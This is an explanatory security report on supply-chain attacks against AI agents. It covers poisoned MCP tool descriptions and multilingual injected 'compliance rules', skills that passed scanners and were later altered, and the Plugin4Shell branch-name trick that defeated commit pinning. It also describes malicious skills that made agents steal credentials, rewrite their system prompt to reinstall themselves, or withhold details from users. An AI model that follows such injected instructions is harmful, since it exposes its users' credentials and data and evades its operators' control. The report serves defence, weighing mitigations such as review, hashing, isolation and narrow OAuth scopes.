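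A company can download a library, compare it with its public source code and keep a copy. With a remote server, the company can only observe the answers, and the publisher can replace the program that produces them without releasing a new version.

The magazine's account doesn't make clear whether the 70% and 67% describe all the MCP servers in the survey or only those Ox had flagged as suspicious. If they cover only flagged servers, they probably make MCP servers as a whole look worse than they are. Among flagged MCP servers, 22% had prompt injection or tool poisoning and 16% had code that runs during installation or import. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. A scanner that checks only for malicious code would therefore miss many of the components Ox considers dangerous.

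### The dispute over responsibility

Under the safety principles in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, applications should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted "unless obtained from a trusted server" and must get the user's consent before calling a tool. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles.

The exception for trusted servers brings back the original difficulty. Under this rule, if the company trusts the mail server to deliver mail, it also trusts whatever the server's publisher writes. The rule is hard to follow for untrusted servers too, because a model can't use a tool without reading its description.

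The maintainers apply the same rule to annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" or "destructive" that a server attaches to its tools. In a March 2026 Model Context Protocol post, they suggest that an application might automatically approve read-only tools from a trusted server and ask for confirmation before running destructive ones. A dishonest publisher could label any tool read-only, so the labels are useful only after the company has decided which publishers to trust.

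Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses to four organisations, and all five reports were rejected:

- The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the protection against changed descriptions is "host-side review of tool calls", which leaves it to the application.
- LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, replied to one report that its library is meant to pass on information exactly as the server supplies it, and to another that the software was working as intended.
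- Microsoft replied that an attacker would already need to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted.
- deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other service. It agreed to explain this better in its documentation.

Each position is reasonable for a company that assumes its customer chose the server deliberately. Together, they leave the customer to do a check that none of the software does. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) rated weaknesses on the application's side as the most severe in its threat analysis, which supports putting more of the work on applications.

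A similar argument arose in April 2026 over a different weakness. Ox Security showed that some programs built on MCP would run whatever a user entered as the startup command for a local server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic's reply that this was not a valid vulnerability, because the user has to permit the change. Anthropic later added a warning to its security policy. Ox argued that tens of thousands of developers could not each be expected to find and fix the same flaw.

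Pillar Security, a firm that sells AI security, found that a malicious remote MCP server could use OpenCode, a widely used open-source coding agent, to run code on a developer's Windows computer during the login step. OpenCode passed a web address from the server to PowerShell, the Windows command program, without quoting it properly, so PowerShell could treat part of the address as a command. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Pillar reported this privately at the end of August 2026. About a month later, OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, confirmed that it had received the report but said that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model".

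Pillar rated the flaw critical, at 9.8 out of 10. It says Anomaly fixed the flaw on 28 September, in version 1.18.33, without publishing an advisory. Tools that automatically flag vulnerable software would therefore not have prompted companies to update.

A threat model is a list of the attacks a product's makers intend to resist. Anomaly is entitled to leave some out, but Pillar has the better case here. A developer who connects to a remote service agrees to send it requests and read its answers, not to let it run programs on their computer. This flaw also had an ordinary fix, which Anomaly made. Poisoned descriptions are harder for everyone to address because a description is only useful if it influences the model.

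### Showing descriptions to people

Invariant Labs proposed that applications show users the full text the model receives. This would expose the soup instruction to anyone who read the converter's description. Most employees won't read it, so the company would do better to have one person review each tool before anyone can connect it.

Reviewers could miss some attacks. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that a description can contain characters that are invisible on screen but still reach the model, though Shaikh and Montaruli tried such attacks in 209 runs and none succeeded. Instructions in German or Chinese that claimed to be compliance rules succeeded 66.0% of the time, and a reviewer who doesn't read those languages might approve them.

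A program can help by searching descriptions for suspicious wording. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that looks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of those nine mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as recommending it for a particular kind of file.

False alarms matter less here than for model files. At that rate, a company with 100 tools would have to read about seven by hand, and only once. The 25 missed attacks are the bigger problem. Some were worded as policies, and others arrived in the tool's results, which a review of descriptions doesn't cover.

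Asking users to approve each call adds another check if the dialog shows every input, but people get tired of dialogs and choose "always allow". In an Ox Security analysis of more than 15,000 MCP servers, one such approval later covered a sensitive file (Muncaster, 2026, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*).

### Freezing descriptions at approval

A publisher can show a reviewer a harmless description and change it after approval, which security researchers call a rug pull. Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits both recommend that the application guard against this. The application would store a hash of each tool's description and schema at approval, check every new tool list against it, and ask for another review if anything had changed. MCP has no built-in mechanism for this.

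The July 2026 version makes the comparison easier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, and the protocol has also given the lists a fixed order. Applications can keep a copy of a list, but this doesn't freeze it, because the server sets how long the copy is valid and the application then fetches whatever the publisher offers next.

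Freezing a tool's description doesn't freeze its code. If the tool runs on the company's own machine, the company can also pin the package to a specific version, but a remote server has no package to pin. Anyone who had pinned an earlier, clean version of postmark-mcp would have escaped the copying. Many people instead set their servers to "latest". Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes an analysis by the security firm Noma, which points out that these servers fetch any new version each time the agent loads.

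Ox found that 82% of the malicious components were already malicious in the first version it observed. Freezing those components at the approved version would preserve the attack, so the first review has to catch most of them. Fewer add-ons are altered after review, but careful reviewers are more likely to have approved these.

### Separating servers

The currency converter could affect the email only because the model that read its description could also send mail. The company could run the converter in a separate agent with no other tools. The main assistant would pass that agent an amount and accept only a number back, so it would never read the converter's description.

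The benefit grows with the number of servers. A study summarised in *MCP Poses Security Risks* put the chance of an exploitable combination at 36% with two servers, 71% with five and 92% with ten. These figures are close to what one would get if every server independently brought a 20% chance of trouble:

1 − 0.8^2 = 36%, 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%, 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

They measure whether a weakness exists, not whether anyone has used it.

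Separating tools by server isn't always enough, because one server may offer a dangerous combination by itself. Noma found that half of the servers able to send data out also took in untrusted text and had access to sensitive data. The assistant also can't email a contract summary unless the same system can both read contracts and send mail. Separating the converter removes one source of untrusted text from that system, but a supplier's contract may also contain instructions. Handling the contract safely requires a design such as CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from choosing actions.

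## Plugins and skills that change after they are approved

The assistant's plugin influences the model more directly than a tool's description does, because the company installed the plugin so that the model would follow its instructions. The plugin contains a skill, which is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, for a task such as summarising contracts. An agent gives a skill roughly the same authority as a user's own request, according to The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site.

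After a company reads and approves a plugin from a public marketplace, the version that runs six months later may differ from the one it read. Marketplaces and agent developers have tried to prevent this by restricting who can publish, scanning plugins, and fixing each plugin to one reviewed version. In 2026, attackers and researchers found ways around all three measures.

### ClawHub and the week-old account

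ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. Koi Security, the firm that studied postmark-mcp, audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found that 341 (12%) were malicious, The Hacker News reported.

Nearly all of them, 335, used the same trick. Their professional-looking documentation listed programs to install first. On a Mac, following the list installed Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Many of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube helpers, and some used misspellings of "ClawHub" as their names.

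The 12% mostly reflects one busy campaign, so it is a poor guide to skills in general. Snyk scanned 3,984 ClawHub skills and confirmed malicious instructions in 76, or 1.9%. It also found at least one critical security problem in 534 skills, but a critical problem can be a careless mistake.

ClawHub's account rule was little evidence of a skill's origin, since an attacker only had to register a week ahead. After the campaign, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills. ClawHub hides a skill once four people have reported it, but some of them may notice the problem only after installing the skill. Anyone with four accounts could also hide a harmless skill.

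### A harmless skill with one wrong address

By June, ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh, were using automatic scanners to look for malicious skills. AIR, a young security firm, set out to show that a skill could pass such scanners and turn harmful later. The Hacker News describes the experiment:

1. AIR's researchers wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google.
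2. They submitted it to a GitHub collection with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which are GitHub's version of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so people who found the skill saw the whole collection's stars.
3. They ran it through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones on skills.sh. Every scanner marked it safe.
4. They advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
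5. After many people had installed it, they rewrote an outside web page that the skill directed agents to read. The new page instructed agents to download and run a script.

The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used the addresses to count the agents it had reached. AIR reported reaching about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The Hacker News points out that these figures come from AIR alone, and that AIR ended its report with a pitch for its own skill marketplace.

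The method is better established than the number. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed the experiment from its traces on GitHub, including the submission, its review and the skill itself. Hoppe found no malicious line in the skill. Its opening steps direct the agent to read the documentation for Stitch's software kit, treat that documentation as "the ground truth", install the kit if it is missing, and spare the user the technical details.

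Hoppe's main point is that a careful author would write much the same instructions for a new and fast-changing software kit. The instruction never to display the user's key also looks like good practice, though it makes the agent disclose less about what it is doing. The only thing wrong with the skill was the documentation address, which belonged to AIR, not Google. A reviewer who didn't know where Google keeps its Stitch documentation would probably not have noticed.

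Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that the skill was pulled, but Hoppe found the file still in the GitHub collection on 23 September. Anyone who installs it relies on AIR to keep the outside page harmless. If AIR let the address lapse, a stranger could register it and write new instructions for every agent that still had the skill.

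### The gap between review and use

A review covers a component at one moment, but the agent uses it later. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic version, a program checks that a file is safe, somebody swaps the file, and the program opens the replacement. AIR could likewise change the page after the review, at any point while someone still had its skill installed.

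The scanners also examined only the skill's own files and did not follow its links, so they would have missed even a page that was harmful from the beginning. Scanners can also fail on the files they do examine. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), published three weeks before AIR's report, describes four malicious skills that the firm built to get past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Three of the four took less than an hour to devise and build. Anyone can run the scanner in advance, so an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

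Running a skill and watching what it does can reveal more than reading its files. ap Verlag's *Blindflug bei KI-Agenten* reports results from Permiso, a security firm now owned by Okta. Permiso completed 35,286 runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing suspicious software, and found that one skill in 40 was malicious. It also says that scanners that only read files missed 4,384 of the 4,773 threats (92%).

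The 92% probably overstates how badly those scanners do on skills. They missed all 4,037 of the malicious code packages in Permiso's data. If those packages are part of the 4,773, as they appear to be, then the other threats come to

4,773 − 4,037 = 736, of which the scanners missed 4,384 − 4,037 = 347, or 47%.

Missing about half the threats is still poor. But Permiso's sandbox also supplied the verdicts used to score the scanners, so these figures can't show how many threats the sandbox missed.

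AIR's skill would also have passed a sandbox test in the first weeks, because the outside page still led to Google's real documentation and an agent that followed it would have installed the real software kit. Daily retesting would help, but a web server can send one page to a known tester and another to everyone else.

Removing the outside page from the process is safer. The company could reject any plugin that takes instructions from an outside address, or copy the page into the plugin and block the agent from fetching the original. Somebody would then have to update the copy whenever the documentation changed, which would be significant work for a new product like Stitch but not for a plugin that summarises contracts.

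### The skills.sh campaign

In August 2026, Zenity Labs, the research group of a security company, reported that criminals had been exploiting the same gap on skills.sh. They published harmless copies of existing skills under similar names. After the copies had built up downloads, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect passwords, keys and cloud credentials and send them out.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* stresses that this figure counts installs, not users, and that Zenity could not say how many people the attack had harmed. Some of the installs presumably date from when the skills were still harmless, although those copies became dangerous if they later updated.

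GitHub and Vercel, the cloud company that runs skills.sh, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's warning, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. That stopped new installs, but users had to delete the copies already on their machines themselves.

Deleting the skill wasn't always enough. Zenity found one skill with an instruction for the agent to rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions it reads at the start of every session) so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Another skill replaced the tool that Claude uses to create skills with an imitation. A company that finds a malicious skill should therefore check what else the agent has changed and replace any credentials the agent could read.

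### Taking over the repository

The skills.sh attackers had to attract their own users. An attacker who takes over an established skill gets its existing users at once.

Some marketplaces make this easier because they store only a link to each skill's GitHub repository. If the owner changes their GitHub username, a stranger can register the old one and put a different repository at the old address, much as Unit 42 did with abandoned author names on Hugging Face. In March, CraftedSignal (2026) summarised a study that found 121 skills pointing to seven repositories that strangers could take over this way. The most popular of the skills had just over 2,000 downloads.

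AIR later reported a much larger number of skills, 925, used by about 134,000 agents, under the name SkillJacking. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* explains that these skills drew instructions or other files from dead links, which AIR itself registered. This was therefore a demonstration, and Sequoia, which has invested in AIR, presents it as one. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* is less clear, saying the skills "were hijacked out from under their maintainers", which sounds like the work of criminals. The demonstration shows how many skills someone could have taken over, but not that an attacker had done so.

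Criminals take over repositories on a large scale, usually with stolen GitHub tokens. In March, attackers put malicious code into hundreds of Python repositories, some of them for machine-learning research. The Hacker News' *GlassWorm Attack Uses Stolen GitHub Tokens to Force-Push Malware Into Python Repos* (2026) explains that they replaced the latest change in each repository with an altered version that kept the original message, author and date. Someone looking through the project's history on GitHub would have seen nothing new.

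A larger wave came in November. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that attackers used 4,833 stolen accounts to put malicious code into 8,093 repositories between 10 and 12 November. They were looking for secrets such as cloud credentials and keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The figures come from the security firm Aikido.

In some projects the attackers undid their change after about 50 seconds. A scan that looked at such a repository once a day, at a random time, would have had only a small chance of seeing the malicious version:

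50 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 0.06%, or about one in 1,700.

Neither campaign specifically targeted agent skills. But if a marketplace only links to a repository, its users receive whatever the repository contains when they install or update, even if an attacker put it there less than a minute earlier.

### Commits, branches and hashes

Pinning is the usual defense against all of these changes. Whether it works depends on how the marketplace identifies the approved version, and therefore on a few details of Git, the program most projects use to store their code's history.

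Git gives every commit, or saved state of a project, a 40-character hash, which it calculates from the files, message, author, dates and previous commit's hash. The attackers in March could copy a commit's message, author and date, but changing the code still changed the hash.

A branch is a name, such as "main", that points to a commit. It normally moves forward each time somebody adds a commit, so installing from a branch does not pin the code to a fixed version. Each repository has one default branch, which people get if they don't ask for anything else. Tags are meant to keep pointing to the same commit, but the attackers who compromised Trivy moved them.

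Hashes don't have this weakness, because nobody can practically write different code that produces the same hash. A plugin marketplace therefore stores the 40-character hash of the commit that its reviewers approved. An agent downloads the repository and uses Git to check out that commit, which places its files on the disk.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing comparison

On 17 September 2026, AIR published a flaw it called Plugin4Shell in how four popular coding agents carried out that last step. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the approved commit from Git but never checked that they had received it.

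Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains how that could go wrong. Git lets people give a branch almost any name, including one that looks exactly like a commit's hash. When the same 40 characters match both a branch and a commit, Git chooses the branch. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack worked like this:

1. The marketplace's reviewers approve a harmless commit and store its hash.
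2. Someone who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch with that hash as its name. They point the branch at different code and make it the default.
3. The agent downloads the repository and asks Git for the approved hash.
4. Git finds the branch and places the attacker's code on the disk.
5. The agent reports that it has installed the approved commit.

The hash itself held up throughout. The attacker's commit had its own, different hash, and Git could have reported it if the agent had asked. The agents were using the approved hash as a label to look up, and a label can point to anything. The repair is to use it as a fingerprint as well. After the checkout, the agent should get the hash of the commit that is actually on the disk and continue only if

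hash of the commit on disk = hash that the reviewers approved.

Constantin says the fix takes one line of code. Gemini CLI needed the same comparison for a slightly different reason. It fetched the right commit but then referred to it by FETCH_HEAD, Git's temporary name for whatever was fetched last. An attacker could name the default branch FETCH_HEAD, and Git would then use that branch instead of the fetched commit.

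AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything after installing the plugin. When reviewers approve a new version, the marketplace replaces the old hash with the new one. Claude Code and Codex then updated the plugin automatically by default, fetching the new version in the background through the same unchecked step. An attacker could submit a harmless improvement, wait for its approval and create a branch named after the new hash. People who had installed the plugin months earlier would then receive the attacker's code.

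Automatic updates normally improve security because users get fixes without having to remember to install them. Here, they exposed a plugin's existing users as well as its new ones. Turning updates off would have protected existing installations from the swap, but new users could still have received the wrong code.

### Who fixed it

AIR found the flaw in May and told the four companies in June. Help Net Security and Constantin report the same responses, which stood as follows on 21 September:

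| Agent | Response | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 | Update |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | Update |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix | Install only plugins hosted on GitHub |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring it and will not fix it | Move to another agent |

The advice for Copilot follows from GitHub's reply. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub does not allow branches or tags whose names imitate a commit's hash. AIR agrees, but replies that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Bitbucket allows such names, and so does any Git server that a company or an attacker runs.

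Both sides have the facts right but disagree about who should do the checking. GitHub's rule protects Copilot's users only while the plugin stays on GitHub. A comparison inside Copilot would protect them wherever the plugin was hosted, and it would take Microsoft very little work to add. A company that uses Copilot should find out whether Microsoft has added one since.

Gemini CLI's users are in a worse position. According to AIR, installing plugins only from hosts such as GitHub doesn't block the attack, and every existing installation will stay vulnerable. Google advises users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent, which lacks the plugin pinning that the attack exploits. Switching avoids this flaw, but companies that relied on pinning will need another way to ensure that Antigravity runs only plugins they have reviewed.

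AIR has a commercial interest in the flaw looking serious, because it sells a marketplace for agent add-ons and a filter that blocks unsafe ones. It states that customers who use both "were not affected by Plugin4Shell". AIR also calls the flaw the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is doubtful given the hijackable skill repositories of the previous year. The report's headline refers to millions of affected agents, but the flaw could have harmed only people with a plugin from a repository that an attacker controlled. For three of the four agents, that repository also had to be hosted somewhere other than GitHub.

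There is good evidence that the flaw exists. AIR built working attacks against all four agents, and Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their software after AIR's report. GitHub, in its reply, disputes how far the problem reaches on its own site, but not how Git behaves. AIR's attacks were demonstrations, so they don't show that criminals used the flaw before the fixes came out.

### What a working pin leaves open

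A company whose agent now makes the comparison can rely on its pins for more than before, though still not for everything that may change after approval:

| What changes | Does the pin block it? |
|---|---|
| The publisher adds harmful code to a later version | Yes, until someone approves that version |
| A stranger takes over the repository | Yes, because the stranger's code has a different hash |
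| Someone rewrites an outside page that the plugin reads | No |
| A package that the plugin installs gets a new version | Only if the company has pinned that package too |

The pin would have stopped the skills.sh clones from turning harmful on machines that already had them. It would not have helped with AIR's landing-page skill, because the skill's own files never changed. It also doesn't help with a skill that was already malicious when the reviewer approved it, as the ones on ClawHub were from the start.

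The packages an MCP server depends on are easy to overlook, and they can change even when the server is pinned to one exact release. James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, studied a server pinned this way in the company's lab. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of packages, although nobody had touched its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles encryption.

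The server's developers had supplied a lock file, which fixes every package to an exact version and hash. But the program that started the server ignored it and selected package versions from PyPI again each time it rebuilt the installation, about every two days.

The problem extended beyond one lab. Corelight reviewed 35 servers, most of them from public catalogs, and found that the recommended installation for 23 would fetch packages from a public registry at every launch, installation or build. Plugins can have the same problem if they install their own packages.

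Corelight then froze five servers completely by pinning each to a commit, installing it once from its lock file, starting it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks it started these servers 457 times, and the packages matched the original list every time.

The drawback of freezing is that old packages keep their security holes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions it would otherwise have fetched that day. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. A company that freezes its components and then forgets to update them may end up less safe than one that had accepted every update.

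For a plugin as small as the assistant's, it is simpler to follow Hoppe's advice and write the skill oneself. Anthropic's documentation strongly recommends using skills only from trusted sources, as ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* notes, but AIR's skill borrowed a well-known collection's stars and passed every scanner, so it can be hard to tell which sources deserve trust. Writing one's own serving library would be impractical, but instructions for summarising a contract might fill a page, and someone on the legal team probably knows better than a stranger what they should contain.

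If the company prefers to keep the marketplace's plugin, it can store its own copy, remove outside links, pin the packages and assign someone to review updates. The script needs only the text of the contract, so the company can also run it without network access or the service account's credentials. A harmful script could then not send the contract to anyone. The plugin's written instructions are harder to confine, because the model follows them.

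## The Context.ai connection that opened Vercel's systems

An employee can also give an outside component access to company data without installing anything. Suppose someone on the legal team signs up for a website that turns contracts into slides, and lets it read their work files. The website now holds a token much like the one the company's assistant uses to read the document store, and the IT department may never hear about it. In April 2026 Vercel, the cloud company that runs skills.sh, disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems through a similar connection to an AI tool from Context.ai, a small company.

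### How OAuth passes on access

OAuth is the standard most web services use for these connections. It lets a person allow one application to act on their account in another without handing over a password. With a Google account, it works like this:

1. The application sends the employee's browser to Google with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. One scope might cover reading the calendar and another sending email.
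2. The employee signs in to Google, with a second factor such as a code from a phone if the company requires one. Google shows the list and asks for consent.
3. Google sends the browser back with a one-time code. The application's server exchanges the code for two tokens, and identifies itself with a secret that Google issued to it earlier.
4. The application attaches the first of these, the access token, to every request. Google checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request. The token usually lasts about an hour.
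5. When the access token expires, the application sends Google the other one, the refresh token, and gets a new access token. A refresh token can last for months, and the employee doesn't have to be present.

OAuth improves on the earlier practice of giving applications the account password, which gave them access to the whole account. It also lets an employee cancel one application's access without affecting the others.

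But the password and the second factor protect only step 2. Like the assistant's delegated token, an access token normally works for anyone who presents it, so a thief who copies one doesn't need to log in. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) adds that these grants survive a password change and that companies rarely review them after the first approval.

The thief's requests also look like the application's own. They appear in the logs under its name, and it is normal for an AI tool to read files from a data centre at three in the morning. A security team that watches for strange logins won't find one, because the thief didn't log in.

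### From an office tool to Vercel's customers

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, a consumer product in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, in June 2025. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications through another company's service, which Context.ai does not name.

Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, by the security firm Wiz, wrongly counts Vercel among Context.ai's customers. A company usually reviews a supplier before buying from it, but here there was no purchase to prompt a review. Context.ai also states that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but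 Vercel's bulletin doesn't contradict its account and also describes the product as a tool that one employee used.

Vercel (2026) describes the rest of the attack in a bulletin last updated in October. The attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's account in Google Workspace, Google's email, file and calendar service for businesses. The attacker used that account to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there entered one of Vercel's internal environments and began listing and decrypting customers' environment variables.

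How the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account is still not public. Trend Micro suggests three possibilities: a shared company login, passwords found in the employee's email or files, or another connected tool.

Developers often put database passwords and provider keys in these variables, which are settings a program receives at launch. Trend Micro estimates that a single Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables. Vercel encrypted them in storage, but it has to decrypt them to run a customer's program. Developers could mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read its value back later, but they had to turn that setting on for each variable. An account with enough access could see the values of all other variables in plain text. Encryption in storage would protect those values if a disk were stolen, but it did not protect them from an intruder who came in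 through an employee's account.

Vercel has not said how many customers had variables compromised. It first identified a "limited subset" of customers, then found a small number of more affected accounts after searching more of its logs. It also found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to this incident. Working with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security firm Socket, Vercel confirmed that nobody had tampered with the packages it publishes. Such tampering would have spread the damage much further.

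The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered the stolen data for $2 million. Known members of the group denied involvement, and nobody has verified what the seller had. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attackers. He cited how quickly they moved and how well they understood Vercel, but this is also consistent with skilled people using good scripts.

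### What is established about the dates

Trend Micro initially reported that the attackers had compromised Context.ai's connection to Google in about June 2024, a date it marked as confirmed, and stayed for 22 months. On 21 April 2026 it changed the start to February 2026 and the duration to about two months, and apologised for overstating how many customers were exposed. The original date was already hard to believe because Context.ai didn't release the Office Suite until June 2025.

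The new starting point isn't firmly established either. Trend Micro says the password-stealing program Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer, reportedly after the employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. It cites Hudson Rock, the news site CyberScoop and Context.ai's bulletin, but Context.ai's statement doesn't mention any infection.

| Date | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
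| About February 2026 | Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer | Trend Micro, citing Hudson Rock and CyberScoop |
| March | An intruder enters Context.ai's servers on Amazon's cloud and probably copies users' tokens | Context.ai |
| March | Someone uses a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace | Context.ai; the month is Trend Micro's |
| March to April | The attacker reads customers' variables | Vercel; the months are Trend Micro's |
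| 10 April | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer that a key has leaked | The customer, in a post that Trend Micro cites |
| 19 April | Vercel and Context.ai publish their accounts | Both companies |
| 16 October | Vercel completes its repairs and closes the incident | Vercel |

The customer who received OpenAI's warning said the key had never existed outside Vercel. If so, stolen keys were circulating at least nine days before Vercel told anyone to replace theirs. This is one person's report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew about the theft by then.

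### Drift, and Anthropic's business software

A larger theft of the same kind had already happened in August 2025. Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales software company Salesloft, talks to potential customers on a company's website. To record those conversations, it connects to the company's account at Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials that would get them into more systems.

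Google analysts told The Hacker News (2025) and CyberScoop that they knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, though Google's report doesn't give a number of victims. These are organisations the attackers could have reached, and fewer may have lost data.

The first estimate of the damage left out some of Drift's connections. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, and Salesloft indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google cancelled those tokens too, and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as stolen.

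In Google Workspace, the attackers could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. At Vercel, one connected account gave attackers a way into the company's internal systems. The number of stolen tokens is therefore a poor measure of the harm, which also depends on what each account can access.

The Drift attackers used stolen tokens, but their traffic still differed from Drift's. Larsen and colleagues list the programs the attackers used and the network addresses they connected from, many of which belonged to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A company that compared this traffic with Drift's usual requests could have noticed the difference. A rule that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's own servers would have refused the requests that came through Tor.

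Other suppliers' software can also let an intruder in. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through third-party sales and administration software. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but not to customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and shut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing, while Cathedral said it had kept its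 data access to a minimum. The 12 hours exclude several days in which Cathedral tried and failed to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Neither side has named the software or the flaws, so it isn't clear whether OAuth tokens played any part.

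### Asking an administrator first

The simplest fix is to let employees connect only applications that an administrator has approved, a setting Google Workspace offers. This would have stopped the attack on Vercel at the consent screen, unless an administrator had approved Context.ai.

A busy administrator might well have approved Context.ai, which in 2025 was an ordinary young company with a useful product. An administrator can judge who made an application and what access it wants, but usually can't see how well the maker guards its tokens. Requiring approval would have done little against the Drift theft, because companies had connected Drift on purpose. Trend Micro recommends treating each connected application as a supplier, with an initial review, periodic renewal and monitoring in between.

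If employees have to wait two weeks for approval to connect a tool, some will paste the contract into it by hand or send it to a personal account. The company then has no record of the access and no token to cancel. A short list of approved tools and a decision within a day would avoid much of this.

### Smaller permissions and shorter lifetimes

An application that makes slides doesn't need access to a user's whole Google account. Google has a scope that covers only the files a user opens with the application or creates in it, which would be enough for most presentations. If the Vercel employee had granted only that scope, the thief would have had a few documents and no email. This would probably have made the next step much harder, but nobody outside the investigation can say it would have stopped the attack, because one of those documents might have contained a password.

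Narrow scopes would also have helped in the Drift attack. The attackers queried support cases as well as contacts and sales opportunities. A chat agent that looks for new customers probably doesn't need old support cases, where people sometimes paste passwords.

Narrow scopes give users more consent screens and fewer features. For example, an agent that can see only chosen files can't search the rest for last year's figures. Many applications also request all their permissions at once, so an employee must either grant them all or not use the application.

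Short lifetimes are less effective than they sound. Access tokens already expire within about an hour, and the problem is the refresh token that replaces them. A company could make every connection lapse after a month unless the employee approves it again. With 200 employees and five applications each, that would mean

200 × 5 × 12 = 12,000 approvals a year,

and people who see that many consent screens stop reading them. It might not have helped Vercel either. Trend Micro dates both the theft of the token and its first use to March, so the attacker may have needed only days. An attacker who is still inside the application's servers can also copy each new token as it arrives.

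Expiry works better for connections that nobody uses. Vercel hasn't said when the employee signed up for the Office Suite or whether they still used it. If they had tried it once and forgotten about it, a rule that cancelled connections after 30 idle days could have removed the token before the theft. Such a rule causes users almost no inconvenience.

### Tokens bound to a key

A different approach makes a stolen token useless by itself. DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, is an addition to OAuth that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023. It ties an access token to a secret key:

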